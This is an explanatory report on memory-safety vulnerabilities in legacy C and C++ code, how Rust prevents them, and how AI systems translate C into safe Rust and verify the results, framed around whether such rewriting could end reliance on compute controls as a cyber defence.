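# Rewriting legacy software in memory-safe languages with AI, and whether it could end reliance on compute controls as a cyber defence

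## Memory-unsafe code and the idea of buying time to replace it

C is a programming language from the early 1970s, and C++ grew out of it about a decade later. Both give programmers direct control over a computer's memory, which helps them write fast programs that run even on very small machines. Much essential software is written in C or C++. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) gives operating systems and aircraft control as examples. Much of this software is legacy software, meaning older code that is still in use, often with few tests and few people who understand it.

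Neither language offers memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use, and only while that memory is still valid. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the Memory Safety Problem, Once and for All*, says the lack of it causes 60 to 70 per cent of the security vulnerabilities that Microsoft, Google and others report. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency recommend memory-safe languages, and CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes them as the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of flaw.

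Following that advice for existing software means rewriting it. Doing this by hand is slow and costly, but AI systems can now translate C into Rust, a memory-safe language, and can also find and repair flaws in the original code. One argument for restricting access to advanced AI chips is that powerful AI could help many more people carry out cyber attacks, and a restriction buys time to prepare. If AI can replace or repair enough vulnerable code in that time, the restriction might no longer be necessary as a cyber defence.

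### How a memory error becomes a break-in

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of bytes, each with a numbered address. A pointer is a value that holds an address. The stack is the part of memory that holds the data of whichever functions are running. It grows when a function starts and shrinks when the function ends. The heap is for data whose size the programmer cannot know beforehand, such as a message from a user. The program asks for a block of a certain size (allocating), gets back a pointer to it, and returns the block when it has finished (freeing). *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the Rust Project's official handbook, explains that each allocation needs exactly one matching free. C leaves this to the programmer, and Schesch and Ernst (2026) observe in *Agentic C to Rust translation* that the rules are easy to break.

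An attack can work on the stack alone. The following password check is adapted from an example by Wallach, who manages research programs at DARPA, the US military's research agency:

```c
char typed[8];
int success = 0;

strcpy(typed, input);
if (strcmp(typed, "s3cr8tpw") == 0)
    success = 1;
if (success)
    printf("Welcome!\n");
```

The first line sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the user's input. The second creates a flag, `success`, with the value zero. `strcpy` then copies the input into the buffer without checking whether it fits. The program sets the flag to one if the input matches the password, and lets the user in if the flag is anything other than zero.

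Suppose the flag sits directly after the buffer in memory, and an attacker types the letter A nine times. The first eight fill the buffer, and the ninth lands in the flag, which on an ordinary PC now holds 65, the code number for A. The password comparison fails, so the program skips the step that sets the flag to one. But the flag is no longer zero, so the program lets the attacker in. Writing past the end of a buffer like this is called a buffer overflow. Even the correct password causes one, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to mark the end of a text. That ninth byte does no harm here only because it replaces a zero with a zero.

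An overflow can do worse than let an attacker past one password check. The stack also stores the address where the program should resume when a function ends, and an attacker who overwrites that address can make the computer run instructions of their choosing. "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" described such attacks in 1996, when they were already well known. Intruders often use an overflow to enter an organisation's network and then move from machine to machine inside it, according to a *Secure by Design Alert* that CISA and the FBI wrote in February 2025. The agencies class buffer overflows as "unforgivable defects", partly because many manufacturers still do not use well-documented, effective ways to prevent them.

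Reading past the end of a buffer can be as damaging as writing past it. Wallach cites Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The code did not check the length stated in an incoming message, so an attacker who overstated it could read sensitive data from memory beyond the buffer.

A use-after-free error occurs when a program frees a block of heap memory but keeps the old pointer and later uses it again. By then the block may belong to another part of the program. *CWE-416*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example in C where the program frees a block when something goes wrong, then passes the same pointer to the function that logs the error. This may crash the program, or leak data if the block now holds something secret. If the block now holds the address of a function that the program will call, an attacker who can write through the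 old pointer can take over the program by replacing that address with one of their own.

Software makers have spent decades trying to contain these errors without giving up C. Wallach lists a dozen methods, including fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks it, and sandboxing, which confines a program to limit what a successful attack can reach. Memory errors have persisted despite these methods. DARPA's *TRACTOR*, which outlines a research program on automatically translating C to Rust, is based on the view that bug-finding tools are not enough and that the language itself should reject unsafe programs.

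### How Rust prevents these errors

Many languages manage memory with a garbage collector, a component that regularly searches for unused memory while the program runs. This extra work makes these languages a poor fit for much of what C does. Rust instead uses its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, to check a set of ownership rules. A program that breaks one of these rules does not compile. Because the checks happen before the program runs, they add nothing to its running time.

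In Rust, exactly one variable owns each value. When the program leaves the section of code where that variable exists, Rust frees the value's memory. Because programmers do not write the instruction to free it, they cannot free it too early or twice. The Rust Project gives the example of a variable `s1` that owns a piece of text, and a line of code that assigns `s1` to `s2`. If both variables then pointed to the same block of memory, Rust would free it twice, which can corrupt memory. Instead, the assignment moves ownership to `s2`, and the compiler rejects any later use of `s1`.

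Handing over ownership for every small task would be tedious, so Rust also has references, which let code use a value without owning it. The Rust Project's *References and Borrowing* gives two rules for them. The first is that a reference must never outlive the data it points to. For example, a function that creates a piece of text and returns a reference to it will not compile, because the text is deleted when the function ends. The second is that at any moment a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it.

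That last restriction exists because aliasing, where two variables lead to the same data, can cause harm once the data changes. Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, from a teaching edition of the same handbook, gives the example of a list that holds three numbers and has no room for more. A variable refers to the third number. The program then adds a fourth, so it allocates a bigger block of memory, copies the numbers across and frees the old block. The variable now points into freed memory, and using it again would be a use-after-free. Rust's compiler rejects the program because it changes the list while a reference to it is still in use. If the programmer moves the addition to after the last use of the reference, the program compiles.

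The compiler often cannot know how long an input will be, so Rust guards against buffer overflows by checking array accesses against the array's length while the program runs. According to Google's Rust course, the compiler removes the check where it can prove an access safe. When a program tries to read the hundredth element of a three-element list, C may return whatever is at that place in memory. Rust stops the program with an error message, as Brown University's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* demonstrates. This keeps an attacker from using the overflow to break in, though the crash can still take a service offline. In the Rust version of the password check that Wallach presents, the input is stored in a text value as long as it needs to be, so the program treats nine A's as a wrong password.

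Rust's safety guarantees do not make a program correct. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists faults that the language still counts as safe: a program can freeze because two of its parts are waiting for each other, keep memory it no longer needs, get a sum wrong because the result is too large to store, or delete the production database.

The guarantee covers safe Rust only. The Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust* lists five more operations that a programmer can use inside a block of code marked `unsafe`. The most important for old software are following a raw pointer and calling a function whose conditions the compiler cannot check. A raw pointer is a C-style address that may not lead to anything valid, and the unchecked functions generally include those in C. The other three operations concern global variables that can change, a C-like data type named `union`, and certain promises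 about how a type behaves. Rust's ordinary checks on references still apply inside the block.

Unsafe blocks exist partly because the compiler rejects some correct programs. For instance, it will not let safe code split an array in two and change both parts, because it cannot verify that the parts do not overlap. Rust's standard library does this with a small unsafe block, inside a function that first checks that the split point lies within the array. Programmers can call that function from safe code. Unsafe blocks are also necessary for low-level work such as writing an operating system, because the underlying hardware provides no safety guarantees.

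Any memory error in a Rust program must trace back to a block marked `unsafe`, so reviewers know where to look. This helps less as the unsafe blocks grow, and a program written almost entirely in them gets hardly any of Rust's memory protection.

### From discovery to installed patch

A memory error can sit in a program for years before the software's maker, an outside researcher or an attacker finds it. To do damage, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the error in an attack, such as the nine A's in the password program example.

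A researcher who wants the flaw fixed will normally report it privately to the maker, and CISA asks makers to run a disclosure programme for such reports. The maker then writes and publishes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CISA lists CVE-2022-0185 as an example of a buffer overflow. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the maker has a patch, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

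A patch protects only the systems it is installed on. Its release can put unpatched systems at greater risk, because the public notice and the changed code help attackers find the flaw. This is why, as Barrett-Wilt writes, users must constantly update their systems. A phone can update overnight, but updating operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and grid switches) is harder because it may mean stopping the equipment.

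A patch typically removes one flaw, whereas a complete and correct rewrite in safe Rust removes all of a program's buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, including those nobody has found. Like a patch, the rewrite protects nobody until it is deployed. CISA also warns that rewriting one component in a memory-safe language does not fix unsafe code in the libraries around it. Because rewriting takes so much effort, the agency recommends doing it in phases, using memory-safe languages for new code and, over time, for the most exposed and most privileged parts of the old code.

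### Compute controls as a bridge

Compute controls limit who can obtain or use the advanced chips needed to train and run powerful AI. Restrictions on chip exports are one form. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a far more drastic one, the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical period "to buy more time for humanity to prepare", as quoted by Windows Central. Either form could delay widespread access to AI that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, but neither fixes the flaws in existing software. Here, "bridge" means the limited period in which compute controls hold back dangerous AI capabilities while people build defences.

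The time compute controls can buy is limited because hardware limits stop fewer people as chips improve and developers learn to get the same capability from fewer of them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more broadly that attempts to control which AI systems exist and how they spread become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they also hinder beneficial uses. It proposes complementing such controls with adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent, and uses cyberterrorism as one of its worked examples. Hardening software is an adaptation in this sense, because once a buffer overflow has been removed, even an attacker with excellent AI cannot exploit it.

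Compute controls would no longer be needed to buy time against cyber attack once other defences were good enough for governments to lift the controls without a large rise in the damage from hacking, even if attacks continued. Governments might still keep the controls for other reasons, such as the fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, which memory-safe code would not prevent. Rewritten software would count towards better defences only once it was running on the machines in service, such as a water utility's pump controllers.

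## The argument for rewriting, stated as a race against attackers

Because a rewrite in safe Rust removes even the memory errors that nobody has found, it might make old software safe within the limited time that compute controls buy. The argument for this rests on six premises:

1. Important software still contains many memory errors that its makers have not found.
2. AI will let far more attackers find and exploit these errors, and compute controls can delay this for a while.
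3. A program written entirely in safe Rust cannot contain buffer overflows or use-after-free errors.
4. AI can translate the old code into safe Rust that behaves the same way, at a price someone will pay.
5. The people who maintain and run the software will switch to the new version before the delay ends.
6. The attacks that remain possible afterwards will do little enough damage for governments to lift the controls.

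The claim about safe Rust follows from the design of the language, if the compiler and any underlying unsafe code are sound. The other premises are empirical, though the last also depends on how much damage governments will accept.

There is good evidence that many flaws remain undiscovered. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) recounts how Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find serious vulnerabilities in very thoroughly tested code, on which fuzzers had run for years. Some had gone unnoticed for decades. An attacker with a similar model could presumably have found them too.

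### Repairing flaws one by one or removing them as a class

Much current work fixes individual flaws. In June, for example, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, an effort in which member organisations contribute engineers and money to fix vulnerabilities in critical open-source software and disclose them through a single process.

Attackers can also use better tools for finding flaws, so these tools do not always favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled conflicts in which both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyber attacks, growth in investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. In the magazine War on the Rocks, they explain that extra searching for software flaws at first mostly helps attackers find ones that defenders have missed. Eventually defenders find all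 the flaws, leaving attackers none to exploit.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a program has 100 flaws and that attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss. If the chance is 10 per cent, attackers find ten flaws on average, and defenders have already fixed one of those, which leaves nine. At 50 per cent, attackers have 25 usable flaws. At 90 per cent they are back to nine, and at 100 per cent they have none. An AI model that raised both sides from 10 to 50 per cent would make the program much less safe, even though defenders would be fixing five times as many flaws.

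Rewriting avoids this dangerous middle stretch for memory errors, because it removes them without having to find them first. It also helps attackers less than a tool for finding flaws does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers and defenders both need to discover vulnerabilities, whereas converting code to a memory-safe language is not an offensive act. A government could in principle allow wide access to a translation service while restricting tools that find flaws, but this would be hard in practice because a general-purpose model that can translate C can probably look for flaws in it too.

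The example with 100 flaws assumes that a flaw is gone as soon as a defender finds it. If nobody installed the patches, attackers who found 90 per cent of the flaws would have 90 to use instead of nine. A rewrite likewise doesn't protect a system until it is installed there. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) cites a more general point by Shevlane and Dafoe, who studied when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They argue that publication helps defenders less when solutions are difficult or costly to spread.

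The Fil-C compiler can also remove the whole class of memory-safety bugs, by adding memory safety to existing C programs without a rewrite. According to LWN, a publication that covers Linux, it records the limits of each block of heap memory beside the block and checks the program's accesses against them. This slows the program down. Some new processors can catch memory errors in hardware, but Wallach asks what that would do for all the older computers already in use. For a program that can tolerate the slowdown, Fil-C could be a quicker fix than a translation, although someone would still have to install the recompiled program.

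### The Great Refactor

The most detailed plan for rewriting on a large scale is *The Great Refactor* (2025), which Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. They propose using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. They would give the work to a focused research organisation, a non-profit that exists for a limited time to reach one technical goal.

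They doubt the market will do this without help, because companies have reasons to secure their own code but not the small shared libraries that everyone depends on. One of their examples is Dnsmasq, a program that handles internet address lookups in many home routers. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers disclosed memory errors that let attackers run their own code on affected devices.

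The organisation would choose libraries by how widely they are used, how well they are maintained, how much they matter for security and how hard they are to translate. Bradley and Sastry suggest starting with libraries that read complex file formats, handle network protocols or perform basic system tasks. Their ideal candidate has few maintainers but enough tests to show whether a translation is correct. Those two conditions are hard to meet together, because neglected code often has poor tests.

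Their budget is $98 million over five years. About $70 million would pay for 43 staff and only $5 million for AI services. Another $10 million would go to the maintainers of existing libraries to help them adopt the new code. Spending far more on staff than on AI fits the pair's view that reviewing translations now takes more time than producing them. Even so, the budget covers only 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. If they divided 100 million lines between them over five years, each would have to check about 5,300 lines every working day, or about one line every five seconds. Most of the checking would have to be automatic, and the plan includes building a system to do it.

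The Great Refactor would cost $1 a line, which is very low by past standards. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

Bradley and Sastry expect it to save about $2 billion. They assume that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. The expected cost of a vulnerability is then $3,000 plus 0.5 per cent of $4.8 million, or $27,000. To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, roughly one for every 1,350 lines. Bradley and Sastry do not give or defend a figure for this, though the estimated saving depends heavily on it. If attackers exploited 0.1 per cent of vulnerabilities instead of 0.5, removing the same 74,000 would save about $580 million, which is still well above the budget. Both totals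 assume that users replace the old libraries.

When Bradley and Sastry published the proposal on 11 August 2025, rewriting 100 million lines by the end of 2029 would have required about 62,000 lines every day. A project that began in December 2026 would need about 89,000. AI has come close to these speeds on a single program. The team at Bun (2026), which makes a JavaScript toolkit, used it to move about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, or about 49,000 a day. But those developers were working on their own software, while the Great Refactor would have to sustain a higher speed for three years across many unrelated libraries.

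The project has not got far beyond planning. In a later call for proposals, IFP reported that Bradley had received grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding a non-profit with this aim. Neither Bradley nor IFP appears to have announced a launch or anything close to $100 million in funding.

### Why faster translation may not be enough

For any one piece of software, rewriting works as a defence against newly capable attackers only if

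**translation time + checking time + adoption time + installation time < time until attackers obtain the restricted capability**

For Dnsmasq, engineers would need to check that the Rust version behaves like the original. Adoption means the maintainer, or a successor, agrees to support it and router makers build it into their products. Installation means the new software reaches the routers in people's homes, some of which may never receive another update.

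The following numbers, in months, are invented to show how the sum behaves:

| | Translation | Checking | Adoption | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 54 |
| Translation 12 times faster | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 43 |
| Installation twice as fast | 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 42 |

Making translation twelve times faster shortens the total time by only a fifth. Doubling the speed of installation saves slightly more. If translation took no time, the other steps would still take three and a half years. The real figures differ greatly between a web browser and a power station, but faster translation saves relatively little wherever the later steps take up most of the time.

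Teams can work on many libraries at once, so a whole programme would take less time than the sum of these totals. Partial progress by the deadline also helps. If the controls fail after three years, the systems that have already switched are still better off.

It is harder to estimate how long attackers would have to wait. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows how quickly the cost of a given AI ability can fall, using the example of an image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs help attackers catch up, but they also let the biggest spenders build more capable systems than before, so those spenders will probably be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities such as exploiting software flaws. Pilz and colleagues call the time before those capabilities spread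 to malicious or irresponsible users a "critical period", and the success of society's defences depends on how long it lasts.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much time compute controls might add. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. Suppose the same were true of hacking ability, and that controls limited attackers to one eighth of the computing power a leading developer had used. The attackers would have to wait for three halvings, or 27 months, to match that developer. In general, limiting them to 1/*k* of the leader's computing power delays them by 9 × log₂ *k* months.

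Under this rule, covering the 54 months of the starting case would require limiting attackers to 1/64 of the leader's computing power. The faster translation cuts the total to 43 months, for which a limit of about 1/27 would be enough. Every nine months saved doubles the computing power attackers could have without beating the deadline, so even a saving that looks small in the table could make the controls considerably easier to enforce.

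The 27-month figure is doubtful for two main reasons. First, progress in image recognition up to 2022 may be a poor guide to progress in hacking today. Second, attackers do not need to train a model if they can get a finished one. Pilz and colleagues warn that once a developer releases a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can reverse its spread. Theft would have a similar effect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the controls would then delay attackers much less.

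Defenders could use the critical period to repair software as well as rewrite it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their best models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, defenders could find 90 per cent and attackers only 10 per cent. Attackers would have one usable flaw on average, compared with nine if both sides could find 10 per cent or both could find 90 per cent. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, and it also makes rewriting seem less essential. But early access helps only if the leading developers, or people they share their models with, use their lead to find flaws in other people's software, and the owners of that software install the fixes. When attackers later get the better model, they can also look for the ten flaws that defenders missed.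 A rewrite would have removed any memory errors among them.

### Whether a partial rewrite helps

Even if the Great Refactor fully succeeded, most C and C++ code would remain unchanged. Larsen (2025), in *Translating C to Rust*, describes legacy C as a "multi-billion line problem". If that means two billion lines, the project's target of 100 million is only 5 per cent of the total. Attackers can choose their targets, so they may move to code that nobody has rewritten. Bradley and Sastry accept a version of this objection. They expect attackers to turn to other methods as memory errors become rarer, and note that many attacks already rely on social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

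How much this matters depends on where the risk lies. If a system has ten components, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can reach and use, the chance that at least one such flaw exists is 89 per cent, and one is enough to break in. If rewriting makes two components completely safe, the chance falls only to 83 per cent. Rewriting five lowers it to 67 per cent, which is still poor protection for half the work.

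Suppose instead that two components have a 60 per cent chance each and the other eight have 5 per cent each. The overall chance of a way in is again 89 per cent, but rewriting the two riskiest now cuts it to 34 per cent. A partial rewrite can therefore help a lot if a small part of the code carries most of the risk and defenders know which part it is.

The best candidates for rewriting are parsers, which turn incoming data, such as a web page or an image, into a form the rest of the program can use. They often have to handle files from strangers, in formats that can be very complicated. Wallach would rewrite them first, and says that hand-written parsers are "arguably" the source of 80 per cent of the CVEs in C and C++ software. That figure is a rough judgement, but his examples show how easily such code goes wrong. cJSON, a C library that reads the common data format JSON, had a flaw that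 made it read past the end of a buffer if a piece of text ended in a backslash. In JSON, a backslash means that another character follows, so the parser looked for one.

Larsen explains that the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, follow a "Rule of Two". It forbids code that meets all three of these conditions at once: it handles untrusted input, is written in an unsafe language and runs outside a sandbox. Developers can comply by rewriting a parser in Rust or by putting the old parser in a sandbox, which may be quicker. The rule also implies that rewriting C code that never handles untrusted input is less urgent.

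Some organisations already work in roughly this order. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group has produced a memory-safe version of sudo, a tool that is a priority because it lets users run commands with an administrator's powers. Weber-Mendez and Gran (2026), in *Four Years of Momentum*, report that the group's memory-safe software is now in use at scale. They also announce a grant of $100,000 for 2026, a thousandth of the $100 million that Bradley and Sastry want for their own work.

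Starting with parsers also makes the work easier. A parser takes in data and produces a result, so engineers can give the old and new versions the same files and compare the results. That should shorten checking, though it won't speed up installation on machines whose owners rarely update them.

A parser in Rust can still misread its input. Wallach gives the example of code injection, where an attacker hides commands in what should be ordinary data and the program runs them. This can happen in any language. An attacker who bypasses the parser, for instance with a stolen password, may also still be able to exploit the old C code behind it.

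## How AI translates C into Rust and how the result is checked

Some tools translate C into Rust by applying fixed rules, without AI. The best known, C2Rust, analyses a C program much as a compiler does and writes matching Rust for each part. This works on large programs. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used it on 15 programs totalling 197,706 lines of C, and the Rust versions passed all the tests. But most of C2Rust's output is unsafe Rust, which protects memory no better than the original C. AI translators aim for safe Rust, and several of them use C2Rust's output as a starting point.

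### What C leaves out

A function that swaps two numbers, an example from kirancodes.me's *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, shows why fixed rules fall short. In C, it looks like this:

```c
void swap(int *a, int *b) {
    int tmp = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}
```

The asterisks in the first line make `a` and `b` pointers to whole numbers. C2Rust's version, slightly simplified, uses raw pointers in the same way:

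```rust
unsafe fn swap(a: *mut i32, b: *mut i32) {
    let tmp = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}
```

In safe Rust, only the first line is different:

```rust
fn swap(a: &mut i32, b: &mut i32) {
```

That line provides guarantees that the C version does not. `&mut` marks a reference that can change a value, and Rust's rules for references require each number to stay valid, and nothing else to use it, while the function is using it. In C, either pointer could be null, meaning that it points to nothing, or could point to memory that the program has already freed.

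The two pointers could also point to the same number. `swap(&x, &x)` is legal C and leaves `x` unchanged, but Rust's compiler rejects the equivalent call. It also rejects the call when the arguments are elements `i` and `j` of the same array, because it cannot verify that `i` and `j` are different. A translator therefore has to check every call to `swap` and rewrite any that break Rust's rules.

C's pointers also don't show ownership. The declaration `int *a` doesn't show whether a function only uses the number or should free its memory afterwards. This is obvious for `swap`, but for a function that handles a network message it may depend on code in another file.

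Buffer lengths are another gap in C2Rust's translations. Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, translated iodine, a program of about 12,500 lines that carries internet traffic inside domain-name lookups. One of its functions decodes names using a pointer to a pointer. To make this safe, the translator must recognise that the inner pointer only marks a position in the message, and replace it with a number that Rust can check against the message's length. C2Rust cannot add that check because C keeps the message and its length as two unrelated values.

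Rule-based tools can recover some of this information. Crown, for example, works out which pointers own their data. But *Translating C To Rust: Lessons from a User Study* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation in which such techniques could not turn 79 per cent of raw pointers into safe references. With *Scylla* (2024), programmers instead tidy up the C code until fixed rules can turn it into safe Rust. The changes were small in its case studies, but the method covers only a subset of C.

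### Translating one function at a time

Language models can infer much of the missing information from names, comments and surrounding code. They also make mistakes, so most systems give them a small piece of the program at a time and test each result. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in two passes, first producing working Rust and then making it safe.

SACTOR splits a program into functions, global variables and data types, then works out which depend on which. If `sort` calls `swap`, it translates `swap` first, so that the model has the finished version when it translates `sort`. If two parts depend on each other, SACTOR stops with an error.

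For each function, the model writes a Rust version that takes the same inputs as the original, using unsafe code where necessary. If the function does not compile, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again, up to six attempts in total. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeTrans* that this kind of repeated repair raised GPT-4o's rate of successful translations from 54 to 80 per cent.

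SACTOR then tests the function by replacing the C `swap` with the Rust one, leaving the rest of the program in C and running the program's existing tests. This works because a foreign function interface lets code in one language call functions in another. If a test fails, the new Rust function is the likely cause, and SACTOR gives the model a record of that function's inputs and outputs. Sartakov's system also traces the old and new versions and shows the model where they diverge.

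The other pass removes the unsafe code and aims for idiomatic Rust, the kind a skilled Rust programmer would write. This makes testing harder because the safe `swap` takes references, so the remaining C code can no longer call it directly. SACTOR has to generate an adapter that converts between the C and Rust interfaces, using notes from the model, such as which length belongs to which pointer. A faulty adapter can make a correct translation fail its tests.

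SACTOR's results show that safe Rust is much harder to produce than working Rust. Using GPT-4o, SACTOR tried to translate 50 programs from CRust-Bench, a collection of C projects. It produced working Rust for 788 of 966 functions, including every function in 32 of the programs, but almost all of this Rust was unsafe. It then made 249 of the 580 functions in those 32 programs safe and idiomatic. Only eight programs had every function converted to safe, idiomatic Rust.

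Better models produce safe versions of more functions. On libogg, a 2,000-line multimedia library, GPT-4o did so for 53 per cent of the functions and GPT-5 for 78 per cent. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

### Keeping the whole program working

Encrust, the system that Sim and colleagues built, begins with a complete program in unsafe Rust from C2Rust and improves it piece by piece. It splits each function into a safe inner function and a thin wrapper that keeps the original name and inputs. For `swap`, the result would look roughly like this:

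```rust
fn swap_safe(a: &mut i32, b: &mut i32) {
    let tmp = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = tmp;
}

unsafe fn swap(a: *mut i32, b: *mut i32) {
    swap_safe(&mut *a, &mut *b)
}
```

The rest of the program can keep calling `swap` with raw pointers. After each change, Encrust compiles the whole program and runs the tests. If five attempts fail, it restores the old unsafe function and moves on.

If a caller passes the same address twice to a wrapper like this, the wrapper creates two references that can both change the same number. This breaks Rust's rules in code the compiler cannot check, and the tests may still pass. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) describes a related fault in the output of another tool, C2SaferRust, which had removed the `unsafe` label from a function that still read from a raw pointer. Programmers who called the function got no warning. Counting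 `unsafe` labels can therefore make a translation look safer than it is.

Mixing old and new code can also introduce memory errors. Suppose a new function takes ownership of some text that an old function still points to. Rust frees the text when the new function ends, leaving the old function with a pointer to freed memory. Encrust therefore tells the model to copy such data instead of taking ownership of it.

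Once the functions are translated, Encrust removes as many wrappers as it can. An AI agent then works on problems that involve several files, using 17 tools for actions such as searching, editing, testing and undoing changes. Many of these problems concern global variables, which any part of a C program can change. For each one, the agent finds every use and chooses a safe replacement. It completed 790 of 1,133 tasks.

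Encrust, again using GPT-4o, reduced unsafe lines by 37.8 per cent overall, and all 15 programs still passed their tests. About 86,000 unsafe lines remained. The tests ran only 945 of the 2,366 functions, so they don't show how the other 60 per cent behave.

Some newer systems give AI agents more control. Schesch and Ernst let an agent act freely within set limits. *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAIL, which uses agents to learn from past mistakes. When a repair fixes a failed translation, TRAIL's Translator agent writes down a general rule. A Challenger agent then writes a small C program, with tests, that might expose a gap in the rule. If the Translator follows the rule and fails, a Refiner agent proposes a correction to the rule, which TRAIL keeps only if the Translator then passes the same challenge.

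TRAIL also tests rules together, because they can conflict. For example, one rule might keep the zero byte that marks the end of text in C, while another drops it. Both could be right if the byte has to stay in memory but should not appear in the text that other Rust code receives. On 100 projects, TRAIL's score for correct behaviour was on average 15.9 per cent higher than the strongest earlier AI system's. The gain is relative, so a score of 50 per cent would rise to about 58 per cent.

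### Evidence that two programs behave alike

Behavioural equivalence means that a translated program does what the original did on every input that matters. SACTOR, Encrust and TRAIL all check this by running tests, which can miss a mistake that appears only on unusual inputs. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, found such a mistake in an AI translation. The C program stored the length of a text in a 32-bit number, which is too small for very long texts. If a text has 4,294,967,299 characters, the stored length is 3, and the program processes only the first three characters. The Rust version tries to process them all and crashes. This bug is unlikely to matter much in practice, but it is a good test of methods of checking a translation.

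A program's existing tests provide the weakest evidence that its translation is correct. They reflect what its developers thought important, but legacy software often has few tests, and hardly any would include a text of four billion characters.

AI or a fuzzer can generate more tests. Eight of the programs in the Encrust experiment came without any, so Sim and colleagues used the fuzzer AFL++ to create 1,000 inputs for each and treated the C program's output as the right answer. They discarded inputs that made the C program crash or give different results on two runs. Such inputs have no reliable right answer, so discarding them was reasonable, but they are also the inputs most likely to reveal memory errors. Even with the generated inputs, the tests reached only 631 of the 1,156 functions in these programs.

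Differential fuzzing feeds the same large set of generated inputs to the original program and its translation, and checks for differences in behaviour. It needs no existing tests and can run for as long as someone will pay for it. One difficulty is giving both programs exactly the same data. Zhou and colleagues report that problems converting data caused nearly half the errors in Flourine, an AI translator that uses this method. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's ongoing work on equivalence testing at scale.

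Fuzzing can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take over 580,000 years. Good fuzzers look for inputs that reach new parts of the code, which helps a lot, but *Heimdall* (2026) notes that differences the tests do not trigger still go unnoticed. For example, a fuzzer would be very unlikely to try a text of four billion characters.

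Symbolic checking treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra. If a program does one thing when *x* is above 63 and another otherwise, the checker can examine two cases instead of billions of numbers. Loops make this difficult because the number of cases can grow with every round. Many tools therefore stop after a fixed number of rounds and miss any difference between the C and the Rust that appears only later.

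Kim and colleagues tried one such tool, VERT, on AI translations of 519 short C programs, with a limit of 14 rounds. It gave no result for 229 of them. It also reported differences in 120 translations that the team proved correct. In more than half of these false alarms, VERT used inputs that broke the function's assumptions, such as a length that did not match the array.

Formal proof is the strongest kind of evidence because it can cover every permitted input and any number of rounds of a loop. Kim and colleagues' tool, R2C2, compiles the C and Rust programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share, and an AI agent tries to prove that the Rust version behaves correctly. For a loop, the agent looks for a statement linking the two programs and proves that if it is true at the start of one round, it will be true at the start of the next, which covers all the rounds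 at once. A separate program, the proof assistant Rocq, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent.

R2C2 proved 486 of the 519 translations correct and found three real mistakes, including the one with the very long text. VERT and another symbolic tool, RustAssure, produced no valid example of any of them. On average, R2C2 took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 per translation.

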